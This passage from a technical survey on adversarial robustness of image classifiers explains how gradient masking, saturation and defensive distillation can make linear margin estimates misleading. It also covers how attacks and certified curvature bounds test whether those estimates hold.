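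It is less clear why the loss bends in the first place. Tramèr and colleagues argue that training favors bending because it weakens the attack, which lowers the training loss. Pan argues that bending hardly changes the training loss and that the weights simply drift. Between two of Pan's checkpoints, 100 batches apart, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on original images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value.

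A 7.5% change in loss may be larger than it sounds, because Pan used label smoothing of 0.4, which trains the network to give the wrong classes some probability. If the smoothing is spread evenly over the ten classes, even a perfect network has a loss of 1.44, while guessing uniformly gives a loss of 2.30. Around a loss of 1.8, a band of 7.5% either way spans almost a third of this range. Pan's other results also suggest that something pushes the weights. Resetting them to their running average whenever validation robustness dropped sharply prevented the collapse for a method with additional penalties, but not for plain FGSM training. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift under plain FGSM.

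The shape of the loss after collapse supports Tramèr and colleagues more directly. Teymourian and colleagues varied the length of the FGSM step when testing a collapsed network. Accuracy was low at a step of 2/255 but high again at 6/255, so images crossed into a wrong class and came back as they moved along the same line. They suggest that the network fits the narrow region reached by the fixed training step but remains vulnerable to shorter steps. There is no obvious reason why random drift would produce this pattern.

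The pattern also explains why a short iterative attack can miss the collapse. In Pan's collapsed network, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, even though the 10-step attack broke the network.

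## When a surface looks flat because gradients are masked

After catastrophic overfitting, a network has large gradients that point the wrong way. A network can also have a gradient and curvature close to zero at an image even though the boundary is near. Both are forms of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients make nearby adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. The flat kind is more dangerous for distance estimates because low curvature is what one would look for before trusting the linear margin estimate.

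### Saturation

The most common cause is the cross-entropy loss. Let p be the vector of class probabilities, and let y be the vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, whose rows are their gradients with respect to the input. The gradient of the loss is

Jᵀ(p − y),

and its Gauss–Newton curvature, which treats the logits as linear, is

Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

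As the network becomes more confident in the correct class, p approaches y, and both p − y and diag(p) − ppᵀ approach zero. The loss then flattens no matter how steep or curved the logits are, just as it does with two classes.

Take two classes and suppose that the logit gap F equals the distance to the boundary. Its gradient then has norm 1, and the linear margin estimate is exact. The boundary is also the place where the loss ℓ reaches log 2, so one could linearize the loss instead and compute

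(log 2 − ℓ) / ‖∇ℓ‖ = (log 2 − log(1 + e^(−F))) / σ(−F).

At a gap of 3 the loss is 0.049 and its gradient has norm 0.047, which gives a distance of 13.6 instead of 3.

| Gap, and true distance | Gradient norm of the loss | Curvature of the loss | Distance estimated from the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 13.6 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 103 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 15,000 |

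For a large gap F, the estimate is roughly 0.69·e^F, so it grows exponentially while the true distance grows linearly. When the gap is a linear function of the input, the estimate always makes the network look safer than it is, because the loss is convex in the gap and rises faster than its tangent as the gap shrinks.

Normalized curvature is still a warning sign, since it stays near 1 for the larger gaps in the table. The number e = 2Mc/g² is another, if it is computed from the loss's own quantities. At a gap of 3, the loss has to rise by 0.645 to reach the boundary, and its curvature along the way is at most 0.25. That makes e about 143 and gives a valid lower bound of 2.1 on the distance.

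Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, found the same trap in CIFAR-10 networks. On training images, the average norm of the loss gradient was between 0.0001 and 0.0007 in three undefended networks, compared with 0.0049 in a network trained on PGD examples. Judged by gradient norm alone, the undefended networks would be the safest. But a 25-step PGD attack with a radius of 8/255 reduced their accuracy on training images to 0%, and the adversarially trained network kept 67%. On test images, where networks are less confident, the order of the gradient norms was reversed, with 0.07 to 0.25 for the undefended networks and 0.02 for the other. (The preprint still contains drafting notes, so its exact values deserve some caution.)

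### Rounding to exactly zero

FGSM and PGD in ℓ∞ use only the gradient's signs, so they still move the input when the gradient is tiny, but not when it is exactly zero.

In the example with a gap of 3, multiplying both logits by ten leaves the boundary 3 away but raises the gap to 30 and reduces the gradient norm of the loss to about 9 × 10⁻¹³. Whether a computer stores this as zero depends on how it calculates the gradient. Single precision, the usual 32-bit format, has no numbers between 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 1. If a network has one output and computes p − y with y = 1, then at any gap above about 17, p rounds to 1 and the gradient is exactly zero.

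In a network with two softmax outputs, the gradient vanishes only at a larger logit gap. The correct class's entry in p − y again rounds to zero, but the rival's entry is 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, which single precision can store even though it can't distinguish 1 − 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ from 1. The computed gradient therefore includes the contribution from the rival's logit but omits the one from the correct class's. It vanishes completely at a gap of about 87 if the hardware replaces the very smallest numbers with zero, or about 103 if it keeps them. Multiplying the logits by ten once more would push the gap past both thresholds.

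Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this effect in a published CIFAR-10 defense. Almost every entry of the defense's loss gradient was zero, so a 100-step PGD attack achieved very little. They then divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which changes none of the network's decisions, and the same attack gave a much more accurate measure of the defense's robustness.

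### Defensive distillation

The best-known historical case is defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The method changes the softmax by dividing the logits by a number T, called the temperature. As *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) writes it, the probability of class i is

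e^(z_i/T) / Σ e^(z_l/T),

where the z are the logits. Training has three stages:

1. Train a network at a high temperature.
2. Use its class probabilities on the training images as new labels.
3. Train a second network on these labels at the same temperature, then set T back to 1 for use.

The paper reports that the method reduced an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on one network and from 87.89% to 5.11% on another, while changing accuracy on original images by less than 1.37 percentage points. It also shows that the gradients vanish as the temperature rises, and presents this as an advantage of the method.

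Much of this apparent flatness comes from lowering the softmax temperature T after training. A network trained at T = 20 needs logits 20 times larger to produce the same probabilities as at T = 1. Suppose the top logit exceeds a rival's by 200. During training, this gap is divided by 20, so the softmax receives a gap of 10. When T returns to 1, the softmax receives the full 200, and the rival's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single precision rounds to zero.

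Carlini and Wagner found two signs of gradient masking in distilled networks, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). The logits were larger than in ordinary networks, and the smaller probabilities rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The original attack used logits, but Papernot and colleagues had switched to softmax outputs for the distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this switch with the original researchers, according to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Returning to the logits and dividing them by the distillation temperature T was enough to get around the defense. Papernot and colleagues later tried to fix the numerical problems, but *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) still lists distillation as an example of gradient masking.

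The temperature would not have affected the linear margin estimate computed from the logits, since T cancels between the gap and its gradient.

### Zero gradients without a defense

Saturation can also occur in classifiers trained without any adversarial defense. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. The task is easy, and most of the networks classified over 99.9% of ordinary bubbles correctly. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap between the logits grows, so training on easy images can push them very far apart.

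In a test on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles, the loss gradient of a ResNet-20 trained on ordinary bubbles was exactly zero at all 1,000. For a small convolutional network, it was zero at every filled bubble but at none of the empty ones, where the wrong class still had an average probability of about 10⁻²¹. A linear classifier had no zero gradients.

To find the cause, Mahmood and colleagues worked through the last layer by hand for two similar images. One had a gap of 36.6 and a nonzero gradient, and the other had a gap of 97.8 and a gradient of zero. They attribute the zero to underflow, which is right but incomplete. At a gap of 97.8, the rival's probability is 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which single precision can still store, with reduced accuracy. The gradient is therefore zero only if the software or hardware rounds such small numbers to zero.

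The remedy was to attack the logit gap instead of the loss. The results below are robust accuracies for two ResNet-20 networks under APGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. One network was also trained on artificial marks that were hard to classify.

| Training images | Attack maximizes | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With hard marks | the loss | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
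| With hard marks | the negative gap | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary bubbles only | the loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary bubbles only | the negative gap | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

At a radius of 255/255 an attacker can replace the entire image, so any remaining accuracy means the attack failed. For the network trained with hard marks, the boundary was within 4/255 of every image tested, but the loss-based attack missed it for 16.8% of them. In a separate gradient check, 17.9% of bubbles had a zero gradient in this network, so the images the attack missed probably had zero gradients too.

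The network trained on ordinary bubbles is a counterexample. Its loss gradient was zero at every bubble, but the attack on the gap also failed at 4/255, so the boundary may really have been far away. A zero loss gradient is therefore not evidence that the boundary is near or far.

Mahmood and colleagues believe they are the first to report this condition in networks without a defense. That may be true of gradients that are exactly zero, but very small gradients in ordinary networks were known long before.

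### Choosing between the loss and the logit gap

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* measured such gradients in 2016. For one objective based on softmax outputs, the average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, about half a million times larger. Along the line between the two images, the target class's logit was close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9 for the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

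This correlation supports using logits, but it doesn't show that a linear distance estimate would be accurate. For example, s³ has a correlation of 0.92 with s between 0 and 1, but its linear distance estimate is a third of the true distance.

Carlini and Wagner also compared seven objectives for finding adversarial examples in a chosen target class. Two of these subtracted the target's score from the largest other score, one using softmax outputs and the other using logits. On MNIST, with one way of keeping pixel values valid, the softmax version found an adversarial example for 44% of images in the average case and 18% in the worst case. The logit version succeeded for all images in both cases.

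Croce and Hein made a similar comparison across 43 published networks designed to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. With the same attack algorithm and number of steps, average robust accuracy was 54.0% when the attack maximized cross-entropy loss and 49.5% when it maximized the negative gap. For networks trained against ℓ2 perturbations, the choice of loss made little difference.

The gap is not immune to rescaling, because extreme logits could still cause numerical trouble. Croce and Hein therefore propose dividing it by another difference between logits:

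−(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Rescaling the logits leaves this ratio unchanged. It lowered the average robust accuracy a little further, to 48.5%. The advantage lay mostly in avoiding bad failures, since the plain gap did up to 21% worse on individual networks and was never more than 5% better. The ratio needs at least three classes, so for ballots Mahmood and colleagues kept only its numerator, which is the negative gap.

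The plain gap needs no such correction when used for linear distance estimates, but it can also be flat at an image and fall steeply farther away.

### Measuring over too short a step

A ReLU network is the extreme case, since its logits look perfectly linear until the step crosses a crease. Smooth functions can also look flat near the input and bend farther away. When the logit gap is linear with slope 1 and equals 10 at the input, the second derivative of the loss there is 0.000045. Its average over the 10 units to the boundary is 0.05, about 1,100 times larger.

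Gomes's measurements show how much the distance matters in trained networks. They give the error of a linear prediction of the predicted class's logit, relative to the logit's actual value, on test images:

| Training | Error at 8/255 | Error at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ResNet-18 | 3.85 | 30.2 |
| Ordinary, WideResNet-28 | 4.03 | 60.8 |
| Penalty on the gradients of the logits | 0.49 | 2.44 |
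| Adversarial, PGD at 8/255 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The network with the gradient penalty and the adversarially trained one look almost equally linear at 8/255, but at 16/255 the gradient-penalty network has more than four times the error of the other. Some of the growth in the table may come from how Gomes defines the error, because dividing by a logit close to zero inflates it. For a quadratic function, doubling the distance would multiply the absolute error by only four.

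A suitable step for measuring gradient change is at least as long as the distance one wants to rely on. For the kinked function 1 − 0.1t − 0.9·max(0, t − 1), a step as long as the linear estimate changes the gradient by nine times its original size. Dividing the change by the original gradient's size also makes the result independent of the scale of the logits.

Linearization error depends on the choice of images as well as the step. Gomes tested a network trained with adversarial interpolation, a published method. On training images it had the smallest linearization error of all 25 networks, 0.014 at 8/255, and PGD left its accuracy at 99.0%. AutoAttack reduced this to 60.5%, so more than a third of the training images had adversarial examples that PGD did not find. The surface was flat mainly around the training images, since the network's linearization error on test images was 2.97, far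 above the 0.43 of the adversarially trained network.

The direction of the gradient also carried almost no information at those images. Gomes compared the gradient at each training image with the gradient at the boundary point that DeepFool found. The average cosine was 0.006, compared with 0.75 for the adversarially trained network. A small linearization error along the gradient is little help if the gradient does not point toward the nearest boundary.

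### Training on the estimate itself

If a training objective rewards a large linear margin estimate, the network can satisfy it by moving the boundary away or by flattening the gap at the training images. The second option may be much easier. Suppose that s is the distance to the boundary and a training image lies at s = 1. With F = s, the estimate is 1, as it should be. Now add a single ReLU:

F = s − 0.99·max(0, s − 0.9).

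The boundary has not moved, but at the image the gap is 0.901 and the slope is 0.01, so the linear margin estimate is about 90. Training measures the gradient only at the data, so the objective does not capture the slope's return to 1 a short distance away.

Elsayed and colleagues trained with an objective of this type. For each rival class i, the loss in the notation used here is

max(0, γ − F_i / (ε + ‖∇F_i‖_q)),

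where γ is the margin they want and ε is a small constant, 10⁻⁶, that prevents division by zero. The loss is zero once the linear estimate reaches γ. Over the rival classes, they take either the sum or the maximum. They can also apply the loss to hidden layers, using the gradient with respect to a layer's output instead of the input. In practice they add a small amount of cross-entropy, which makes training easier, and cap the loss for stability when the denominator is small.

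This objective directly rewards flattening only if training differentiates its denominator. Elsayed and colleagues recompute the denominator for every batch but treat it as a constant when they calculate the weight updates. This avoids second derivatives and saves memory, but it also removes the direct incentive to shrink the gradient, because training differentiates only the gap in the numerator. On MNIST they also tried differentiating the denominator and found little difference in accuracy. This doesn't show whether flattening occurs, since a network can reduce the gap's gradient at the data points without changing its accuracy.

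Treating the denominator as constant creates a different problem. Let F = a·s, where training can change a. The linear estimate is s for every a, so increasing a doesn't improve it. But when an update holds the denominator fixed, a larger a increases only the numerator, so the update increases a. The gain disappears when the denominator is recomputed for the next batch, and the update increases a again. The logits can therefore keep growing without any benefit to the margin.

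The loss would stop this growth if the estimate reached γ, but γ was set very high. For CIFAR-10 it was 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000, while the estimate at the input averaged about 100 on test images, so the loss must have stayed active for nearly every image. Other parts of training, such as weight decay, may have limited the size of the logits, which Elsayed and colleagues do not report.

This matters for the robustness tests, which used FGSM and its multi-step version. The description of these attacks doesn't specify the loss function. If it was cross-entropy, larger logits could have saturated it and weakened the attacks. On ImageNet, a white-box FGSM attack, which uses the tested network's own gradients, left the margin-trained network with 44% accuracy and the ordinary one with 33% at a perturbation size of 0.1. The ordinary network's 33% shows that this test is lenient, because an undefended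 network usually keeps almost no accuracy under a good multi-step attack.

Elsayed and colleagues also tested perturbations computed from a separate network trained with cross-entropy. These don't depend on the gradients of the network under test, so saturation in that network cannot weaken them. With perturbations of size 0.1 on MNIST, the best margin-trained network kept 90% accuracy and the ordinary one 67%. This is better evidence of a real improvement, but the gap could also arise because perturbations tend to transfer best between similar networks, and the ordinary network had the same kind of training as the one used to compute them.

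None of these tests measured the distance to the boundary. The paper plots an average "distance to boundary" during training, which reached about 100 with the margin loss and 70 with cross-entropy, but this is the linear estimate, which training was designed to increase. It is unknown how much of the increase came from moving the boundary.

### Obfuscated gradients, flat and jagged

The design of some defenses masks gradients regardless of what the network learns. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call such gradients obfuscated. They examined nine defenses accepted at the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

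They distinguish three causes. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, because the defense includes a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients come from randomness when the network is in use. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation. The paper doesn't classify them by the shape of the surface, but the shape largely follows from the cause:

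| Cause | Surface near an image | Effect on the linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered by a step function | Flat, with jumps | Infinite |
| Shattered by rounding to zero | Flat | Infinite |
| Shattered by division by nearly zero | Jagged | Usually too short |
| Stochastic | Jagged | Changes from run to run |
| Vanishing | Flat | Too long |
| Exploding | Jagged | Too short |

Thermometer encoding is a step function that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros showing which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel almost never alters this code, so the gradient and every higher derivative are zero almost everywhere. But if pixel values are spread evenly and the thresholds are 0.1 apart, an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.031 can push about six in ten across a threshold.

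Buckman and colleagues reported that thermometer encoding gave 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and 80% with it. Athalye and colleagues attacked the networks using gradients computed through a smooth approximation of the encoding's steps, and accuracy fell to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding achieves more than 30%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

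A surface can also look flat because its gradients vanish. If each of 100 successive computations shrinks the gradient by a tenth, only 0.003% of it remains at the end. If each enlarges it by a tenth, the gradient grows almost 14,000-fold, and the same kind of design produces a jagged surface. PixelDefend, a defense of this type, uses a generative model to clean each image before classifying it. Its reported robust accuracy of 46% fell to 9% when Athalye and colleagues replaced the unusable gradients with approximate ones.

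Stochastic defenses look jagged because two gradients computed at the same point differ. If randomness alone changes the gradient by an amount r, a curvature measurement with finite step h has an error of about r/h, which grows without limit as h shrinks. The surface averaged over many random draws may still be smooth and have a nearby boundary. Against a defense that randomly switches off neurons, an attack that averaged ten gradients at each step reduced accuracy to 0% at a radius of 0.031. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, report that most of the apparent robustness of defenses based on random noise often comes from this kind of obfuscation.

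The same neuron-dropping defense also divided by numbers near zero, which made its gradients explode, so one defense can obfuscate gradients in several ways. Only two of the nine defenses did not obfuscate gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training.

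## Testing and proving that an estimate can be trusted

The errors in a linear margin estimate arise between the data point and the boundary, so measurements at the point alone cannot rule them out. But the distance to any input that the model assigns to another class gives an upper bound on the true margin, and a proven limit on curvature gives a lower bound. Several quicker checks can expose a bad estimate before one computes either bound.

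### From the arithmetic to the boundary

A hypothetical image with a logit gap c of 2 and a gradient norm g of 4 has a linear estimate of 0.50 in the ℓ2 norm.

The first check is for arithmetic errors. The gap and its gradient should come from the logits, because softmax outputs and the loss can round to zero. Running the whole network again in double precision (64 bits) should give nearly the same estimate. Converting only the finished logits can't restore digits that are already lost. Near 10,000, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.001 apart, so a gap of 0.01 between two logits of that size could be wrong by about 10%. Agreement between the two runs shows that the computer evaluated c/g correctly, but not that the gap is linear.

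The next check is the linearization error at the estimated distance. The linear prediction is zero after a step of 0.50 down the gradient. If the actual gap there is −0.19, the error is 0.19, or 9.5% of the original gap. If the gap follows a parabola along this line, a step of 0.01 would give an error of less than 0.0001, and the gap would look almost perfectly linear. The error may be larger in other directions, so it also helps to search for the largest error by gradient ascent, as Qin and colleagues do during training. Because this search can miss the largest error, it can show that the gap is not linear but can't prove that the gap is linear.

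Repeating the curvature measurement at several step lengths, such as 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the estimated distance, helps to identify the kind of bending. The differences are easiest to see in the change in the gradient before it is divided by the step length. In a smooth network, this change shrinks in proportion to the step. With a single crease, it is zero for steps that stop short of the crease and jumps for steps that cross it. If the network contains randomness, the change stays about the same however short the step is. The largest measured curvature can stand in for M in e = 2Mc/g², but the true M may be larger, so a small e suggests that the estimate is reliable but does not prove it.

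Following the gradient direction until the class changes gives a first upper bound on the margin. If the estimate is 0.50 and the class changes at 0.46, the margin is at most 0.46, so the estimate is at least 8.7% too long. The search should use small steps, because a large one may jump over a thin strip of another class, and it should stay within valid pixel values. If the class never changes along the line, the boundary may still be close in another direction.

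A minimum-distance attack, such as DeepFool (preferably with the quarter steps that Mouton used), searches those other directions. It is best to run several attacks from several starting points and against every rival class, then bisect between the image and each adversarial example to find where the class changes. The shortest distance found is the best upper bound on the distance to the boundary. A fixed-radius attack can also provide an upper bound if it is repeated with smaller radii until it fails, but failure at a given radius does not prove that the boundary is farther away than that radius.

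If the best attack succeeds at a distance of 0.41, the linear estimate is at least 22% too long. The gap is zero at the point the attack found, but the linear prediction there is at least 2 − 4 × 0.41 = 0.36. The largest linearization error is therefore at least 0.36, almost twice the error along the gradient.

The last search uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. If it finds a closer boundary point than the gradient-based attacks did, their gradients were misleading and the upper bound drops again. If it doesn't, a closer point may still exist, because searching thousands of dimensions without gradients is difficult. Gomes ran SPSA, the gradient-free attack also used to check CURE, on a CIFAR-10 network trained with clipped gradients. SPSA left the network's accuracy at 41%, and PGD left it at 11.5%. AutoAttack then reduced it to 0%, so PGD had missed adversarial examples even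 though it did better than SPSA.

One should also check that an attack labeled gradient-free uses no gradients. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) lists the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack as gradient-free, but this attack linearizes the network at every step, much as DeepFool does.

### Warning signs of masking

When every attack fails, the boundary may be far away or the gradients may be hiding it. Athalye and colleagues listed behaviours that point to the second explanation, and Gomes uses three of them:

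- A black-box attack, which sees only the network's outputs, does better than a white-box attack, which can also use its gradients.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails to reduce accuracy to zero, although it could replace the image with one from another class.
- A larger radius does not reduce accuracy, although it allows every perturbation that the smaller one did.

It is suspicious if one gradient step does better than many, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses. In both cases, an attack performed worse than it should have. Gradient masking can cause this, but so can a bug or bad settings, so these signs are a reason to try a better attack, not proof of masking.

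Gomes checked 25 CIFAR-10 networks for these three signs and a fourth, a large difference between FGSM and stronger attacks. Three of the networks were undefended, eleven had simple defences and eleven came from published papers. Six appeared to mask their gradients. The table below shows the accuracies of these six on test images, with two other networks for comparison. The radius is 8/255 except in the last column.

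| Network | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack | PGD, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on least-likely-class steps of 16/255 | 57.0% | 3.0% | 8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Trained on FGSM at 8/255, after collapse | 73.0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on FGSM at 16/255 | 77.0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with clipped gradients | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73% | 39.0% | 4% |
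| Feature scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67% | 39.0% | 0% |
| Not masked: trained on PGD at 8/255 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39% | 27.5% | 0% |
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three signs from Athalye and colleagues missed most of these cases. The unlimited attack failed on only one of the six networks. SPSA beat PGD by half a point on two of the six, and by two points on a network that Gomes does not consider masked, which was trained on PGD at 16/255. These differences are probably noise, since the rounding of the figures suggests that PGD ran on about 200 images and SPSA on about 100. Doubling the radius clearly failed to help the attack in one case, where accuracy under FGSM rose from 77.0% to 88.5%.

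The difference between FGSM and AutoAttack separated the masked networks from the other defended ones much better. It was at least 32.5 points in all six masked networks and at most 12.5 points in the other sixteen, but it was also 43 points in the undefended ResNet-18. A large difference therefore shows that the gradient at the image is a poor guide over the attack distance, whether or not a defence is responsible.

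Adversarial interpolation and feature scatter are the most worrying cases. FGSM, PGD and SPSA roughly agreed on both, and only AutoAttack's larger collection of attacks showed that PGD had missed adversarial examples for about three in ten test images. Agreement between attacks is weak evidence when they are all likely to fail for the same reason.

### Metrics for masking

Gomes also tested five numerical measures of masking, which take less computation than AutoAttack:

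- The norm of the loss gradient.
- The linearization error of the predicted class's logit.
- The cosine between the FGSM perturbation and one from ten steps of PGD.
- The average cosine between consecutive PGD steps, called PGD collinearity.
- The cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the boundary point that DeepFool finds.

(The formula for PGD collinearity appears to compare the total perturbations after consecutive steps. But even if every step were perpendicular to all the earlier ones, those totals would have a cosine of at least 0.71 before any clipping. The reported values go down to 0.04, so they must compare the individual steps.)

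These are the lowest and highest averages in each group of networks, on test images and at 8/255 where a radius applies:

| Measure | Six masked networks | Sixteen other defended networks | Three undefended networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.02–0.74 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.07–0.25 |
| Linearization error | 2.0–11.3 | 0.09–1.1 | 3.9–5.4 |
| FGSM–PGD cosine | 0.07–0.48 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.06–0.29 |
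| PGD collinearity | 0.06–0.31 | 0.43–0.68 | 0.04–0.17 |
| Cosine with the gradient at the boundary | 0.14–0.79 | 0.51–0.91 | 0.34–0.78 |

Three of the measures separate the masked networks from the other defended ones without overlap. One of them, linearization error, fails on training images, where adversarial interpolation and feature scatter have the two smallest errors of all 25 networks. Gomes recommends the other two, the FGSM–PGD cosine and PGD collinearity, which still separate the groups on training images.

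That recommendation is reasonable, but the test was partly circular. Gomes had identified the masked networks largely by how much strong attacks outperformed FGSM, and the FGSM–PGD cosine measures nearly the same thing. Using the cosine to detect masking also assumes that PGD's direction is correct. If masking misdirects both attacks in the same way, the cosine can be high even though neither points toward a nearby boundary. This may be why adversarial interpolation and feature scatter scored 0.45 and 0.48, far above the other four masked networks.

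These scores have no universal threshold either. Gomes notes that they depend on the architecture, so one needs a robust network of the same type for comparison. They also depend on the radius. For the network trained on PGD at 8/255, doubling the radius lowered the FGSM–PGD cosine from 0.72 to 0.58.

None of the measures distinguishes masked networks from undefended ones. This matters when judging a defence, but much less when judging a distance estimate, because a low cosine is a reason to distrust the estimate for either kind of network.

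Some defences deliberately make gradients point in different directions. Guesmi and Shafique do this by placing a random ensemble of four small trained filters in front of a fixed ImageNet classifier. They argue that this isn't gradient masking because the whole system is differentiable. A ResNet with these filters was 84.7% accurate on original images and 74.3% accurate under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, but the attack targeted the classifier without its filters. They also claim that the defence is robust against attackers who know about it.

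Their theorem covers only perturbations computed from a single filter, but an attacker can use all the filters. If n linear classifiers have the same logit gap c and perpendicular gradients of norm g, the sum of their shortest perturbations has length √n·c/g and reaches every boundary at once. With four filters, this is only twice the distance for one. Disagreement between gradients can therefore make an attack much harder to compute while moving the boundary only a little. An estimate for a network like this should be computed from the logit gap averaged over many random draws.

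### Proving a lower bound

An attack can only give an upper bound on the margin, which a better attack may lower. A lower bound requires a proven limit M on how fast the gradient of the gap can change. The margin is then at least (√(g² + 2Mc) − g)/M, as derived earlier.

Singla and Feizi calculate M from the network's weights. A network with smooth activations bends only at those activations, so the Hessian of a logit is a sum with one term for each hidden layer:

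Bᵀ · diag(a ⊙ φ″(z)) · B.

Here z holds the inputs to the layer's activations, B is the Jacobian of z with respect to the network's input, φ″ is the second derivative of the activation, a holds the derivatives of the logit with respect to the layer's outputs, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The norm of B is at most the product of the norms of the weight matrices up to that layer, times the largest slope of each activation in between. The entries of a have a similar upper bound, based on the absolute values of the later weights. φ″ never exceeds 0.25 for softplus, 0.096 for the sigmoid and 0.77 for tanh.

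With one hidden layer this gives

M = (largest |φ″|) · ‖W‖² · max over j of |v_j|,

where W is the first weight matrix and v_j is the difference between the two classes' output weights for neuron j. Suppose the invented image comes from a softplus network in which ‖W‖ is 4 and the largest |v_j| is 1.5. Then M = 0.25 × 16 × 1.5 = 6, and the lower bound is (√40 − 4)/6 = 0.387.

The margin therefore lies between 0.387 and 0.41, and the linear estimate of 0.50 was between 22% and 29% too large. The upper bound had to come from the attack, because the curvature limit gives one only when e is at most 1, and here e is 1.5. With a curvature limit ten times looser (M = 60), the lower bound would have been only 0.20.

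Singla and Feizi usually computed the lower bound only for the class with the second-highest logit, not for every other class. The nearest boundary may belong to a different class, so most of their certified radii do not strictly guarantee that the network's prediction stays the same.

### When the proof gives the exact margin

Singla and Feizi do not use the closed formula. They choose a number η and look for the input x′ that minimizes

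½‖x′ − x‖² + ηF(x′).

At any boundary point z, the expression ½‖z − x‖² + ηF(z) equals half the squared distance from x, because F is zero there. Its minimum over all inputs is therefore a lower bound on half the squared margin for every η. The minimization is tractable when η lies between 0 and 1/M, where M bounds the curvature of F, because the expression is then convex. The distance term has curvature 1 in every direction, and ηF can reduce that by at most ηM. Bisection then finds the η that gives the largest lower bound. If the minimizing input lies on the boundary, its distance from x is exactly the margin.

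One can work out when this happens. Let z be the nearest boundary point and r the margin. For z to be the minimizer, the two terms must have opposite gradients there, which requires η = r/‖∇F(z)‖. This η is within the allowed range if

rM ≤ ‖∇F(z)‖.

The gradient at z is not known in advance, but the gap falls by c over the distance r and its slope changes at a rate of at most M, so ‖∇F(z)‖ is at least c/r − ½Mr. Substituting this bound into the condition shows that the method finds the exact margin whenever r² ≤ 2c/(3M). For the invented image, this covers margins up to 0.47. The attack has already shown that the margin is at most 0.41, so the method would find it exactly.

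In practice, the curvature limits are often too loose to prove that an estimate can be trusted. Singla and Feizi tested sigmoid networks with two, three and four layers of 1,024 units on handwritten digits. With a penalty on the curvature limit M during training, their method found the exact distance to the boundary with the runner-up class for 44%, 23% and 20% of inputs. Without the penalty, the shares were 2.2%, 0.12% and 0.01%.

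The next table compares the proven limit on curvature with the largest curvature measured at test images. Both are averages over pairs of classes in adversarially trained networks.

| Layers | Measured, no penalty | Proven, no penalty | Measured, with penalty | Proven, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 72 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 19 | 3,295 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 87 | 343,582 | 1.7 | 10.2 |

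The curvature may be higher away from the test images, so the proven limits could be somewhat tighter than they look. But the factor of almost 4,000 in the four-layer network most likely comes from multiplying the norms of successive weight matrices. This assumes that each layer stretches its input as much as possible in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

When M is large, the certified radius is roughly proportional to 1/√M, so a limit that is 100 times too loose makes the radius about ten times too short. The average radii below come from networks without adversarial training, on 150 images each. CROWN, an earlier method, bounds the network's output between linear functions instead of limiting its curvature.

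| Layers | Curvature, no penalty | CROWN, no penalty | Curvature, with penalty | CROWN, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.284 | 0.847 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.246 | 1.078 | 0.398 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.195 | 1.053 | 0.406 |

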